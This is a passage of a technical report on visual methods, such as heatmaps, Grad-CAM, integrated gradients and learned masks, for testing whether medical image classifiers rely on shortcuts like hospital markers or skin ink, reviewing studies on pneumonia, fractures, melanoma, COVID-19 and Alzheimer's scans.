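# Visual methods for testing the robustness of neural networks that classify medical images

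## What robustness means here, and what a visual check is

A neural network for medical image classification takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a brain scan, and outputs a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. These networks often do well on new images from the hospital that supplied their training data and worse on images from other hospitals, other scanners or a noisier machine. Since the 2010s, researchers have used pictures and plots to look for such weaknesses. The best known is the heatmap, an image that marks how much each region of a scan contributed to the network's output. Others include plots of accuracy as images degrade, and artificial versions of a patient's scan with one thing changed. These methods test robustness, a word with several meanings in the literature.

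### Classifiers and their scores

During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs for thousands of images with the correct labels and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error. Developers often start with a network already trained to classify everyday photographs and continue training it on medical images, which is called fine-tuning. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used a standard network with 6,963,081 weights to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Nobody can work out a diagnostic rule by reading seven million numbers, which is much of the reason for using visual tools.

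Two network designs matter in this report, the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records where each filter's pattern appears. Later layers apply more filters to those records, which lets them respond to larger structures. The last layer turns the result into class scores. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. At every layer, it updates each patch's numbers with a weighted mix of the other patches' numbers. These weights are called attention.

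A score becomes a diagnosis once someone picks a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy images that score below it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and it is more informative than plain accuracy when disease is rare. For example, if 1% of patients are ill, a network that labels everyone healthy has an accuracy of 99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

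AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends on which pairs of images the test set contains, so a network can have a high AUROC without detecting any disease.

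### A shortcut, worked through

Suppose two hospitals each supply 100 test images, and 30 of the patients at hospital A have pneumonia but only one at hospital B does. Suppose also that a network recognises only the hospital, perhaps from a marker in the corner of the film, and gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one.

Of the 31 diseased images, 30 come from A, so sensitivity is 30/31, or 97%. Of the 169 healthy images, 99 come from B, so specificity is 99/169, or 59%. For a score with only two values, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, here about 0.78. Counting pairs gives the same answer. Of the 31 × 169 = 5,239 pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, the network ranks 2,970 correctly and 70 wrongly, and ties on 2,199. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

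The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease. Zech and colleagues found a real shortcut of this size. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of their images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. This is higher than in the invented example because the NIH, with little pneumonia, supplied most of the images. Their network, trained on images from both hospitals, reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

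The study also included an external validation, a test on data from a site that supplied none of the training data. The same network scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. This is lower than its pooled score of 0.931, but no worse than its scores within the two hospitals that supplied its training data. The pooled score was misleading because it was higher than the network's score at either hospital.

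To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how they split the pneumonia cases between the hospitals. With 5% prevalence at both hospitals, AUROC was 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 on Indiana data. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.641. The rise is well supported, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the two confidence intervals overlap.

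The same pattern appeared in classifiers for COVID-19. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found high accuracy on X-ray sources that had contributed training images and poor accuracy on sources that had not. They pointed to features such as the X-ray machine and the patient's position in it. Some papers use "external validation" more loosely, so readers need to check what each paper means by it. For Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, data collected separately at a later date can be enough. A second batch from the same hospital would still contain the marker, so the model could still use the shortcut.

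### What can change in an image

A perturbation is an alteration a tester makes to an input image to see how the output or the heatmap changes. Some perturbations, called corruptions, imitate ordinary degradation such as noise, blur or compression. Others rotate the image or cover part of it. Adversarial perturbations come from an algorithm that searches for a change that makes the network err, usually one too small for a person to notice.

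Adversarial tests look for the worst case, but a clinic may care more about the typical one. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how often a prediction stays correct under random changes of a given kind. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, to sort microscope images of bowel tissue into nine classes. It was right on 90.68% of clean images, 62.84% under one of two brightness changes, and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 did better on clean images but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.74%.

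A distribution shift is an unintended difference between the images a network was trained on and the images it is used on. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, distinguish shifts by cause. In a prevalence shift, the share of patients with the disease changes. In a covariate shift, the images themselves change, either because of a new scanner or protocol (an acquisition shift) or because the mix of patients is different (a subpopulation shift). The remedy depends on the cause, because recalibrating the outputs can correct for a change in prevalence but can do serious harm if the scanner changed instead. The two changes may alter the outputs in much the same way.

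The causes often occur together. Pacholec and colleagues imagine a network trained to detect lymphoma in dogs on samples from a referral centre and then used in rural practices, where disease rates, cameras, software and staff all differ. A tester can blur an image to imitate a worse camera, but no list of perturbations reproduces the whole change of setting.

### Three questions under one name

Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 studies in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* and found eight concepts of robustness, including robustness to missing data, wrong labels, altered inputs and new care settings. For visual tests of image classifiers, it helps to separate three questions that papers have discussed under the single term "robustness".

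Prediction robustness means that the network's outputs stay correct when the images change. Retraining stability means that the training process produces networks that rely on the same regions of the image, even with another random start or another split of the data. Heatmap stability means that the tool produces the same heatmap when the image changes slightly. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration call this last property consistency and note that others call it stability or robustness.

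A classifier can be robust in one respect but not in another. In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network to recognise Alzheimer's disease from maps of the brain's grey matter. They trained five versions, each on a different split of the data. Balanced accuracy was similar on held-out patients (0.86 to 0.90) and on scans from a separate Australian study (0.85 to 0.92).

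To find the regions behind those predictions, the researchers computed masks that cover just enough of the brain to make the network miss the disease. They compared masks on a scale from 0 (no regions in common) to 1 (the same regions in the same proportions). Masks for repeat scans of one patient scored 0.94, so the method was consistent. Masks for different patients scored 0.80. When the researchers retrained the network on the same data from a new random start, the old and new masks scored 0.69. Retraining therefore changed the regions more than switching patients did, but this comparison is rough because the retraining score comes from masks fitted to whole groups and the patient scores come from masks fitted to single scans.

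Heatmaps can also change while predictions stay the same. Lago and colleagues lowered the radiation dose in synthetic mammograms, or rotated the images, and found that a lesion detector's heatmaps fluctuated while its accuracy stayed stable. One of their illustrations uses a large rotation, of 50 degrees. It is more worrying when performance drops and the heatmaps stay the same, because they then give no warning of the problem. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays so that the AUROC of a commercial prototype dropped by 8.6% while its heatmaps did not change.

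Retraining stability and heatmap stability are the hardest to distinguish, because researchers can observe the regions a network relies on only through a heatmap or something like it. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, encountered this problem when they compared heatmaps from three chest X-ray networks before and after fine-tuning. They used 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times. The overlap between the heatmaps, meaning the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged between 0.38 and 0.78 depending on the network and the heatmap method. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 looked the most stable (0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201), but with Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 scored higher than InceptionV3 (0.69 against 0.64).

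So a claim that a network "kept looking at the same place" should name the heatmap method used. The experiment used only one training run per network, and its two heatmap methods are closely related. More varied methods could well disagree more.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can be steady and still be wrong in two ways. It can lack faithfulness, the degree to which it marks what the network uses, or plausibility, the degree to which it marks what a clinician would expect. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual statement of this distinction. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers.

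Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They imagined a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this heatmap, even though it would misrepresent how the model reached every answer.

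*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that in medical imaging the mismatch can run in either direction. A heatmap may highlight a lesion even though changing the lesion barely affects the prediction, or it may correctly highlight something clinically irrelevant that the network depends on. The second kind of heatmap is more useful for a robustness test. In the two-hospital example, a heatmap that highlights the corner marker is implausible but correctly shows what the network relies on. Developers who choose a heatmap method because it agrees with radiologists' outlines risk choosing one that hides such markers.

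Faithfulness is hard to test because a retrained network may reason differently even if it makes the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers assume two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. They did not endorse this assumption, and the Alzheimer's result gives grounds to doubt it. Very different networks can fit the same training task equally well, which is called underspecification. If two such networks use different regions of an image, a faithful heatmap should differ between them.

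### What each kind of picture lets one infer

A visual check is a judgement about a classifier's reliability that someone makes by looking at a picture or plot. The five main families of tool support different inferences.

A heatmap, which comes from the network's internal signals or from its response to altered inputs, is best treated as a hypothesis that the network relied on the bright region in that particular image. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, heatmaps highlighted text markers on the X-rays. The researchers then swapped markers between positive and negative images, and compared the change in output with the effect of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

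A learned mask marks a small image region, found by search, that changes the prediction when altered. It supports a firmer claim than most heatmaps do, because it shows that altering this region in this way is enough to change the prediction. Altering other regions might have worked as well.

Corruption curves plot a classifier's performance against the severity of noise, blur or some other degradation. They use only the classifier's outputs and suggest how much degradation it tolerates. They don't explain why it fails or show how it handles untested corruptions.

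Feature plots show each image as a dot and place images close together when the network computes similar features for them. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) describes using these plots to detect scanner bias. If the dots group by scanner, the network's features contain information about the scanner. The plot doesn't show whether the diagnosis depends on that information, and reducing hundreds of features to two dimensions loses some of the structure.

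Generated images are used for the most direct inference, which is about cause and effect. *RoentMod*, a tool that edits chest X-rays, can add one disease to a normal image. Its developers then measure how much a classifier's scores change, including its scores for other diseases. If those other scores change too, the classifier may be using the added disease as a shortcut to predict them. This inference holds only if the generator changed nothing else, so the developers first had readers examine the edited images and discarded any that looked unrealistic or showed an unrequested disease.

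## Early heatmaps and the discovery of hospital shortcuts, 2013–2021

Computer vision researchers developed the first heatmaps while studying everyday photographs. Between 2013 and 2017, they published five methods for computing them, which medical imaging groups adopted almost unchanged. Each method takes a trained network and a single image, and measures how the score for one class depends on the parts of that image. The methods define this dependence differently, so they can mark different regions for the same prediction.

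### Gradients and grey patches

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), used the slope of the score. Let $x$ be the image, $x_p$ the brightness of pixel $p$, and $z(x)$ the network's score for the class of interest before any conversion to a probability. If every pixel changes by a small amount $\delta_p$, the score changes almost linearly:

$$z(x+\delta) \approx z(x) + \sum_p g_p\,\delta_p, \qquad g_p = \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_p}$$

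Here the slope $g_p$ is how fast the score would rise if pixel $p$ became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network, the same procedure that computes weight updates in training, gives the slopes for all pixels at once. The heatmap shows the absolute value of each slope. For a colour image, it shows the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel.

A heatmap based on slopes shows how much a network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, which is easily mistaken for how much each pixel contributes to the score. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of a marker in the corner of an X-ray and then levels off. Once the marker is bright enough, the slope is zero and the marker disappears from the heatmap, even though erasing it would make the score drop sharply.

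Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), made larger changes. They wanted to know whether a network had located the object in a photograph or was using the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and ran the network again at each position. The heatmap value for a region $R$ is the drop in score when the square covers it:

$$O_R = z(x) - z(x_{R \to \text{grey}})$$

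A hypothetical chest X-ray is divided into quarters and has a pneumonia score of 4.0. The lower left quarter contains a cloudy patch of lung, and each upper quarter contains a copy of the same hospital marker. Covering the lower left quarter reduces the score to 2.5, so its heatmap value is 1.5. Covering the lower right raises the score to 4.2, so its value is −0.2. Covering either upper quarter alone doesn't change the score, because the marker in the other is still visible. The heatmap looks reassuring because it is brightest over the diseased lung, but it misses the markers' combined effect. Covering both upper quarters at once reduces the score by 3.0, to 1.0, which is twice the drop from covering the cloudy patch.

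Occlusion can miss evidence that appears in more than one place. The grey square that covers part of the X-ray can also lower the network's score by itself, because the network was not trained on X-rays with grey squares.

### Class activation maps and the score they add up to

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), took the heatmap from inside the network. Their method, class activation mapping, needs a network with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces a set of grids called feature maps, $A_k$, each with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Average pooling reduces each grid to its mean, $F_k$, and a linear layer combines the means into a class score, with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$ called the bias:

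$$F_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j), \qquad z = \sum_k w_k F_k + b$$

The class activation map applies the same weights to the grids before averaging:

$$M(i,j) = \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j)$$

Adding up the map over all its cells and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_{i,j} M(i,j) = \sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) = \sum_k w_k\, HW\, F_k = HW(z-b)$$

Apart from the bias, the map breaks the score down exactly by position. If a 2 × 2 map contains the values 6, 1, −1 and 2, then $z - b$ is their mean, 8/4 = 2.

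This exactness holds for cells of the last layer, but each of those cells draws on a wide area of the image, so a bright cell over the corner may reflect something partly outside the corner. Plotting software also tends to rescale each map so that its brightest cell has a fixed colour. That discards the total, so a patient with a very low score can get as vivid a map as one with a very high score. Finally, each map covers only one class. When a network turns several class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, only the differences between the scores matter. A region that raises every class's score equally is therefore bright in every map but has no effect on the prediction.

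Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, removed the need for that particular ending. It replaces the linear layer's weights with average slopes, and sets negative values to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad L(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i,j)\Big)$$

In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, each of those slopes equals $w_k/HW$. Grad-CAM then gives the class activation map divided by $HW$, with negative values set to zero. The example map becomes 1.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.5. These values add up to 2.25 rather than the 2 that the network computed, because the evidence against the class has been removed. In networks with other endings, the values need not add up to the network's output even before the negative ones are removed.

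Both methods produce coarse pictures. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last layer is commonly a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. The smooth blobs in published figures come from enlarging this grid.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), returned to single pixels and fixed the problem of scores that level off. The user picks a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, and the method adds up the slopes along a gradual blend from the baseline to the real image:

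$$IG_p = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\,dt$$

These values add up to $z(x) - z(x')$ over all pixels. For example, suppose an image has one pixel, and the score equals its brightness up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At a brightness of 3, the ordinary gradient is zero. Between a baseline of 0 and a brightness of 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and zero afterwards, so the integrated gradient is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the whole score. However, the result depends on the baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline gets a value of zero regardless of how the network uses it, so with a black baseline, the blackest parts of an X-ray get a value of zero.

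### From reassurance to suspicion

Medical researchers first used heatmaps mainly to reassure readers. In 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues presented their pneumonia network, CheXNet, with class activation maps that highlighted the affected part of the lung. Readers could easily conclude from these maps that the network had learned what pneumonia looks like.

Conversely, if the bright region lies away from the disease, the network may have learned a shortcut. In an early example from the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. Most of the doctors in the training photographs were men and most of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, it did better on a balanced test set. The example is persuasive because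 the retraining tested the guess that the heatmaps had suggested.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested how well it worked on X-rays from other hospitals. They used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. They trained one network on each of the two larger collections and another on pooled data. The difference in pneumonia prevalence between the collections had inflated the pooled network's score. The AUROCs for pneumonia were as follows.

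| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Each network trained on data from one hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital. The smaller drops these networks showed in Indiana could be due to chance, because Indiana had so few pneumonia cases. The pooled network also did significantly worse in Indiana, so performance fell significantly in three of five comparisons.

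The last column shows that scores on pooled test sets can be misleading. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.862 on the pooled images, well above its score at either hospital. It was trained without any NIH images, so it cannot have learned to tell the two hospitals apart. Perhaps it gave higher scores to Mount Sinai's images, most of which came from portable machines used on patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

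For a screening tool, the pooled and Indiana results differ more than the AUROCs suggest. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, the network trained on both hospitals had a specificity of 70.6% on the pooled images and 23.0% in Indiana, where it would have flagged more than three quarters of the patients without pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, and made no mistakes in 6,254 images. The researchers found out why only when they went through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's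 archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even within one hospital, a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

To see which parts of an image revealed its hospital, the researchers computed 7 × 7 class activation maps for 100 NIH images. They added the bias to every cell, so the average of the cells equals the class score. They then turned each cell's three hospital scores into probabilities, as if that cell were the whole image. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells each gave a probability of at least 95% for the NIH. No image had fewer than 21 such cells.

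Because so many cells were positive, the researchers subtracted the maps for the other two hospitals, and then subtracted the mean, to show what stood out. The resulting heatmaps highlighted the corners of the film, especially the metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side.

The cell counts suggest that the network did not need the token to identify the hospital. With the tokens covered, most of the other cells could still have identified it. Zech and colleagues suggested that differences in image processing or compression might be responsible, and those affect the whole image. Subtracting the mean made the token visible, but it would also have hidden any evidence spread evenly over the image.

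A second gap in the argument is that these heatmaps came from the network trained to name hospitals, so they show what such a network can find in an X-ray, not what the pneumonia network used. The experiment with artificial training sets did test pneumonia networks, and the effect appeared in both directions. When the NIH had nearly all the pneumonia cases, the pooled AUROC was again higher than with an even split, at 0.849, and the Indiana AUROC was lower, at 0.683, though the changes were smaller than when Mount Sinai had nearly all the cases. This is good evidence that the pneumonia networks exploited the origin of the image, but it does not show which visible feature revealed the origin.

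### Hip fractures in matched patients

The following year, some of the same researchers tested for shortcuts without relying on a heatmap. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used about 23,600 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. Their models could predict from the image alone which scanner had taken it, with a rounded AUROC of 1.00. They could predict whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79) about as well as whether the hip was broken (0.78).

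The researchers then changed the test set by pairing each of 207 images showing a fracture with a fracture-free image from as similar a patient as possible. When they matched patients on age and sex, the AUROC for fracture was 0.76. It fell to 0.67 when they also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, hardly better than chance, when they added hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority. The model had been predicting fractures from patient and hospital variables associated with them.

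The model's design made this outcome more likely. The researchers used a network already trained on everyday photographs, reduced its features to ten numbers per image, and trained only a simple classifier on those numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. The training set also had just 572 images with fractures.

A different fracture network, by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, passed a similar test. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched patients, although fewer variables were available for matching. The network cropped the X-ray to the hip joint before processing it at higher resolution, and it was trained on about twice as many images. Its result also shows that matching alone does not greatly lower the score of a classifier that detects the disease.

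### Ink and rulers on skin

In dermatology, researchers could test whether a visible mark acted as a shortcut by drawing it on the patient's skin. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with violet ink before surgery, so ink may be more common in training images of melanoma. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) before and after applying a surgical marker.

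Blue ink markings lowered specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising the number of false alarms among the 107 benign moles from 17 to 58. Input-gradient heatmaps linked the extra false alarms to the markings. Cropping the images to the lesion reduced the false alarms to three.

The same moles appear with and without ink, so the ink almost certainly caused the errors. Cropping is weaker evidence about ink because it also removes the surrounding skin, and the network did better on the cropped images than on the original unmarked ones. The heatmaps added the least, since the researchers already suspected the ink and the photographs alone would have been enough to show its effect.

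Whether ink is a shortcut depends on the training data. In the 12,563 clinical photographs used for *Global Saliency* (2019), ink appeared in 58% of melanomas, 48% of benign moles and 76% of actinic keratoses, which are rough patches caused by sun damage. The researchers also built training sets in which ink was equally common in every class, then compared how much of the resulting networks' heatmaps fell on inked pixels, a comparison that a single heatmap with bright ink cannot provide.

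Rulers raise the same concern, since doctors may be more likely to measure a lesion that worries them. Earlier studies of ink and ruler bias used proprietary data, so *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) recreated the bias in public images by duplicating melanomas that had a ruler or ink beside them. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) hand-labelled two widely used collections for seven artefacts, including rulers, ink, hair, gel bubbles and dark corners.

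A list of artefacts may still miss something. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) describes a more drastic test, in which the researchers removed the lesion itself. They blanked out the colours inside it, then hid its border behind a box, and then removed the information about its size. Networks trained on the remaining images still classified lesions much better than chance, including when they were trained on one public collection and tested on another. This suggests that the two collections share the bias, and that external validation on the second would have missed it. As with Zech and colleagues' hospital network, though, the result shows what information the images contain, and a network that can see the lesion may make less use of the background.

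### COVID-19 and hundreds of rebuilt networks

In 2020, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many training sets combined images from different sources, so the source could serve as a shortcut. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington examined such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), the most complete investigation of the period.

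DeGrave and colleagues first had to rebuild the networks. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the original papers came with directions for training a network but usually not with the network itself. Because training involves randomness, the same directions can produce many different networks. The team designed a network representative of dozens of published ones and created hundreds of slight variations of it.

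The networks did well on held-out images from the original collections, but their accuracy fell by half on an external set, according to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021). This figure comes from a news summary and is not an AUROC, so it is hard to compare with the pneumonia results, but the drop was large.

Some of the heatmaps highlighted the lungs, and others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. A developer who looked at only a few might well have chosen the reassuring ones for publication.

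DeGrave and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks to make COVID-negative X-rays look COVID-positive and the reverse. In these systems, one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The classifiers' predictions usually changed when they were given the altered X-rays. The researchers concluded that the classifiers used the features the generator had altered.

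The conclusion is sound for the alterations taken together, but if the generator changed both the lungs and a marker, either change might have altered the network's output. Swapping markers was a more specific test, and it confirmed that the markers affected the output. The researchers did not measure how much of the drop in performance on external images was due to markers rather than to other differences between the collections.

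The researchers also found that the results depended heavily on the data and only slightly on the network design. They recommended that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative images, so that an image's source would no longer predict its label.

### Linking a shortcut to the failure

A drop in performance at an external hospital can have causes other than a shortcut. Zech and colleagues pointed out that X-rays from Mount Sinai were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other sites. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, whereas most of the Mount Sinai images were of inpatients. Because of these differences, even a network that had learned only genuine signs of pneumonia could score differently at each hospital.

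Researchers can test whether a suspected shortcut contributes to the drop in performance at external hospitals by preventing the network from using it and repeating the external test. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier trained to be insensitive to the direction of the X-ray beam. Hospitals often image patients from front to back when they are too ill to stand, and from back to front otherwise, so the direction carries information about how sick the patient is. The classifier did better at external hospitals than a standard network. This is stronger evidence of the cause than a heatmap or a swapped marker, because it shows that performance recovers when the network relies less on the shortcut.

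Even this method works only when performance drops at a new hospital, and some shortcuts do not cause a drop. Many X-rays labelled with pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. Zech and colleagues warned that a network could learn to detect the tube. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, such a network might do well in external validation and then miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis most. A heatmap could help reveal this shortcut because the tube has a definite position in the image.

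Other shortcuts are properties of the whole image, such as its sharpness or contrast. A heatmap has no obvious way to mark these, and its bright region may fall somewhere irrelevant. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study of COVID-19 X-rays, used networks that each respond to one such property. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the classes in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals.

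A heatmap can also look plausible when the dataset is biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and a second to classify them as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. Their heatmaps agreed with the areas that radiologists had identified as potentially important, but their experiments still showed signs of dataset bias. By then, other researchers had begun to run sanity checks on the heatmap methods themselves and had found that some produced much the same picture after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers.

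## Learned masks and networks that change when retrained, 2017–2022

Occlusion missed the two hospital markers in the invented chest X-ray because it covers only one region at a time. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes a method that can delete any combination of pixels. It keeps a trained network fixed and uses an algorithm to find a learned mask, which marks the smallest deletion that destroys the network's prediction. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues used such masks to compare their retrained Alzheimer's networks.

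### Searching for the smallest damaging change

A mask $m$ gives every pixel $u$ a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with a fill value $\mu$, such as the average colour. Values in between mix the two:

$$x'_m(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu$$

Fong and Vedaldi also tried filling with random noise and with a blurred copy of the image, and they used blur for most of their results. The best mask minimises

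$$\lambda_1 \sum_u (1-m(u)) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert^{\beta} \;+\; f(x'_m)$$

where $f$ is the probability that the network gives to the class in question. The sum with $\lambda_1$ is a charge for every deleted pixel. The sum with $\lambda_2$ is a charge for differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours smooth patches over scattered dots. The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it adjusts the mask while the network's weights stay fixed.

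When the search for a mask is only weakly constrained, it often finds patterns that confuse the network without removing the real evidence. In one photograph, the mask consisted of faint swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it had sharp marks in the sky but left the maypole, which it was supposed to delete, untouched. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi optimised a coarse grid of 28 × 28 cells, enlarged it eightfold, and shifted it at random by a few pixels at each step.

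With these constraints, the masks revealed that the classifier had learned a shortcut. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi altered each object by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the score. Spoons seemed to be more common than jars in the training photographs with that label. Anyone can repeat such a check because a mask specifies an edit to the image. For a photograph of a truck, a competing heatmap method highlighted the rear bumper, but deleting the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850.

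Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method did badly on very small objects, because the penalties on area and roughness favour masks with a simple, well-formed shape. This matters for medical images, where a lung nodule may be only a few pixels wide. The user also has to choose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and different choices give different masks. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removed part of this problem by letting the user fix the mask's area, so that the search only has to find the most effective smooth mask of that size.

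### Restoring lost grey matter

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues extended the original method to three-dimensional brain scans, using scans of 336 people with Alzheimer's disease and 330 cognitively normal people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public research collection. Software turned each scan into a grey-matter map of a little over two million voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, each holding the probability that the tissue there is grey matter. It also warped each map onto a standard brain, so that a given voxel marks roughly the same place in everyone.

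The researchers set aside 100 patients and 100 controls for testing and divided everyone else into five parts. They trained five networks, each on four of the parts, and used the remaining part to decide when to stop training. These five divisions of the data are called folds. The networks' balanced accuracy averaged 0.88 on the ADNI test set and 0.90 on an external set of 76 patients and 429 controls from the Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL).

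Alzheimer's disease destroys grey matter, so the researchers used a fill value of $\mu = 1$, which imitates healthy tissue. Their search looks for the smallest restoration that makes the network classify a patient as normal. It minimises almost the same quantity as before:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_u (1-m(u))^{\beta_1} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert^{\beta_2} \;+\; f(X'_m)$$

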